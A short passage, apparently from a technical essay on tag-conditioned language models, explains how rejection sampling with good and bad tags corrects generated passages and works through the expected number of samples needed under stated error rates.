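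Correcting whole passages is more practical. The developer generates a passage under the good tag, calculates its probability under both tags, and keeps it with a probability of 1 minus the ratio above. This usually rejects passages that are much more likely under the bad tag, and the passages kept follow G if the probabilities are exact. With α and β at 10%, the model has to generate an average of only 1.125 passages for each one kept. After the earlier hostile prompt, with a 5% flip rate in a balanced corpus, it would need about six (own calculation).
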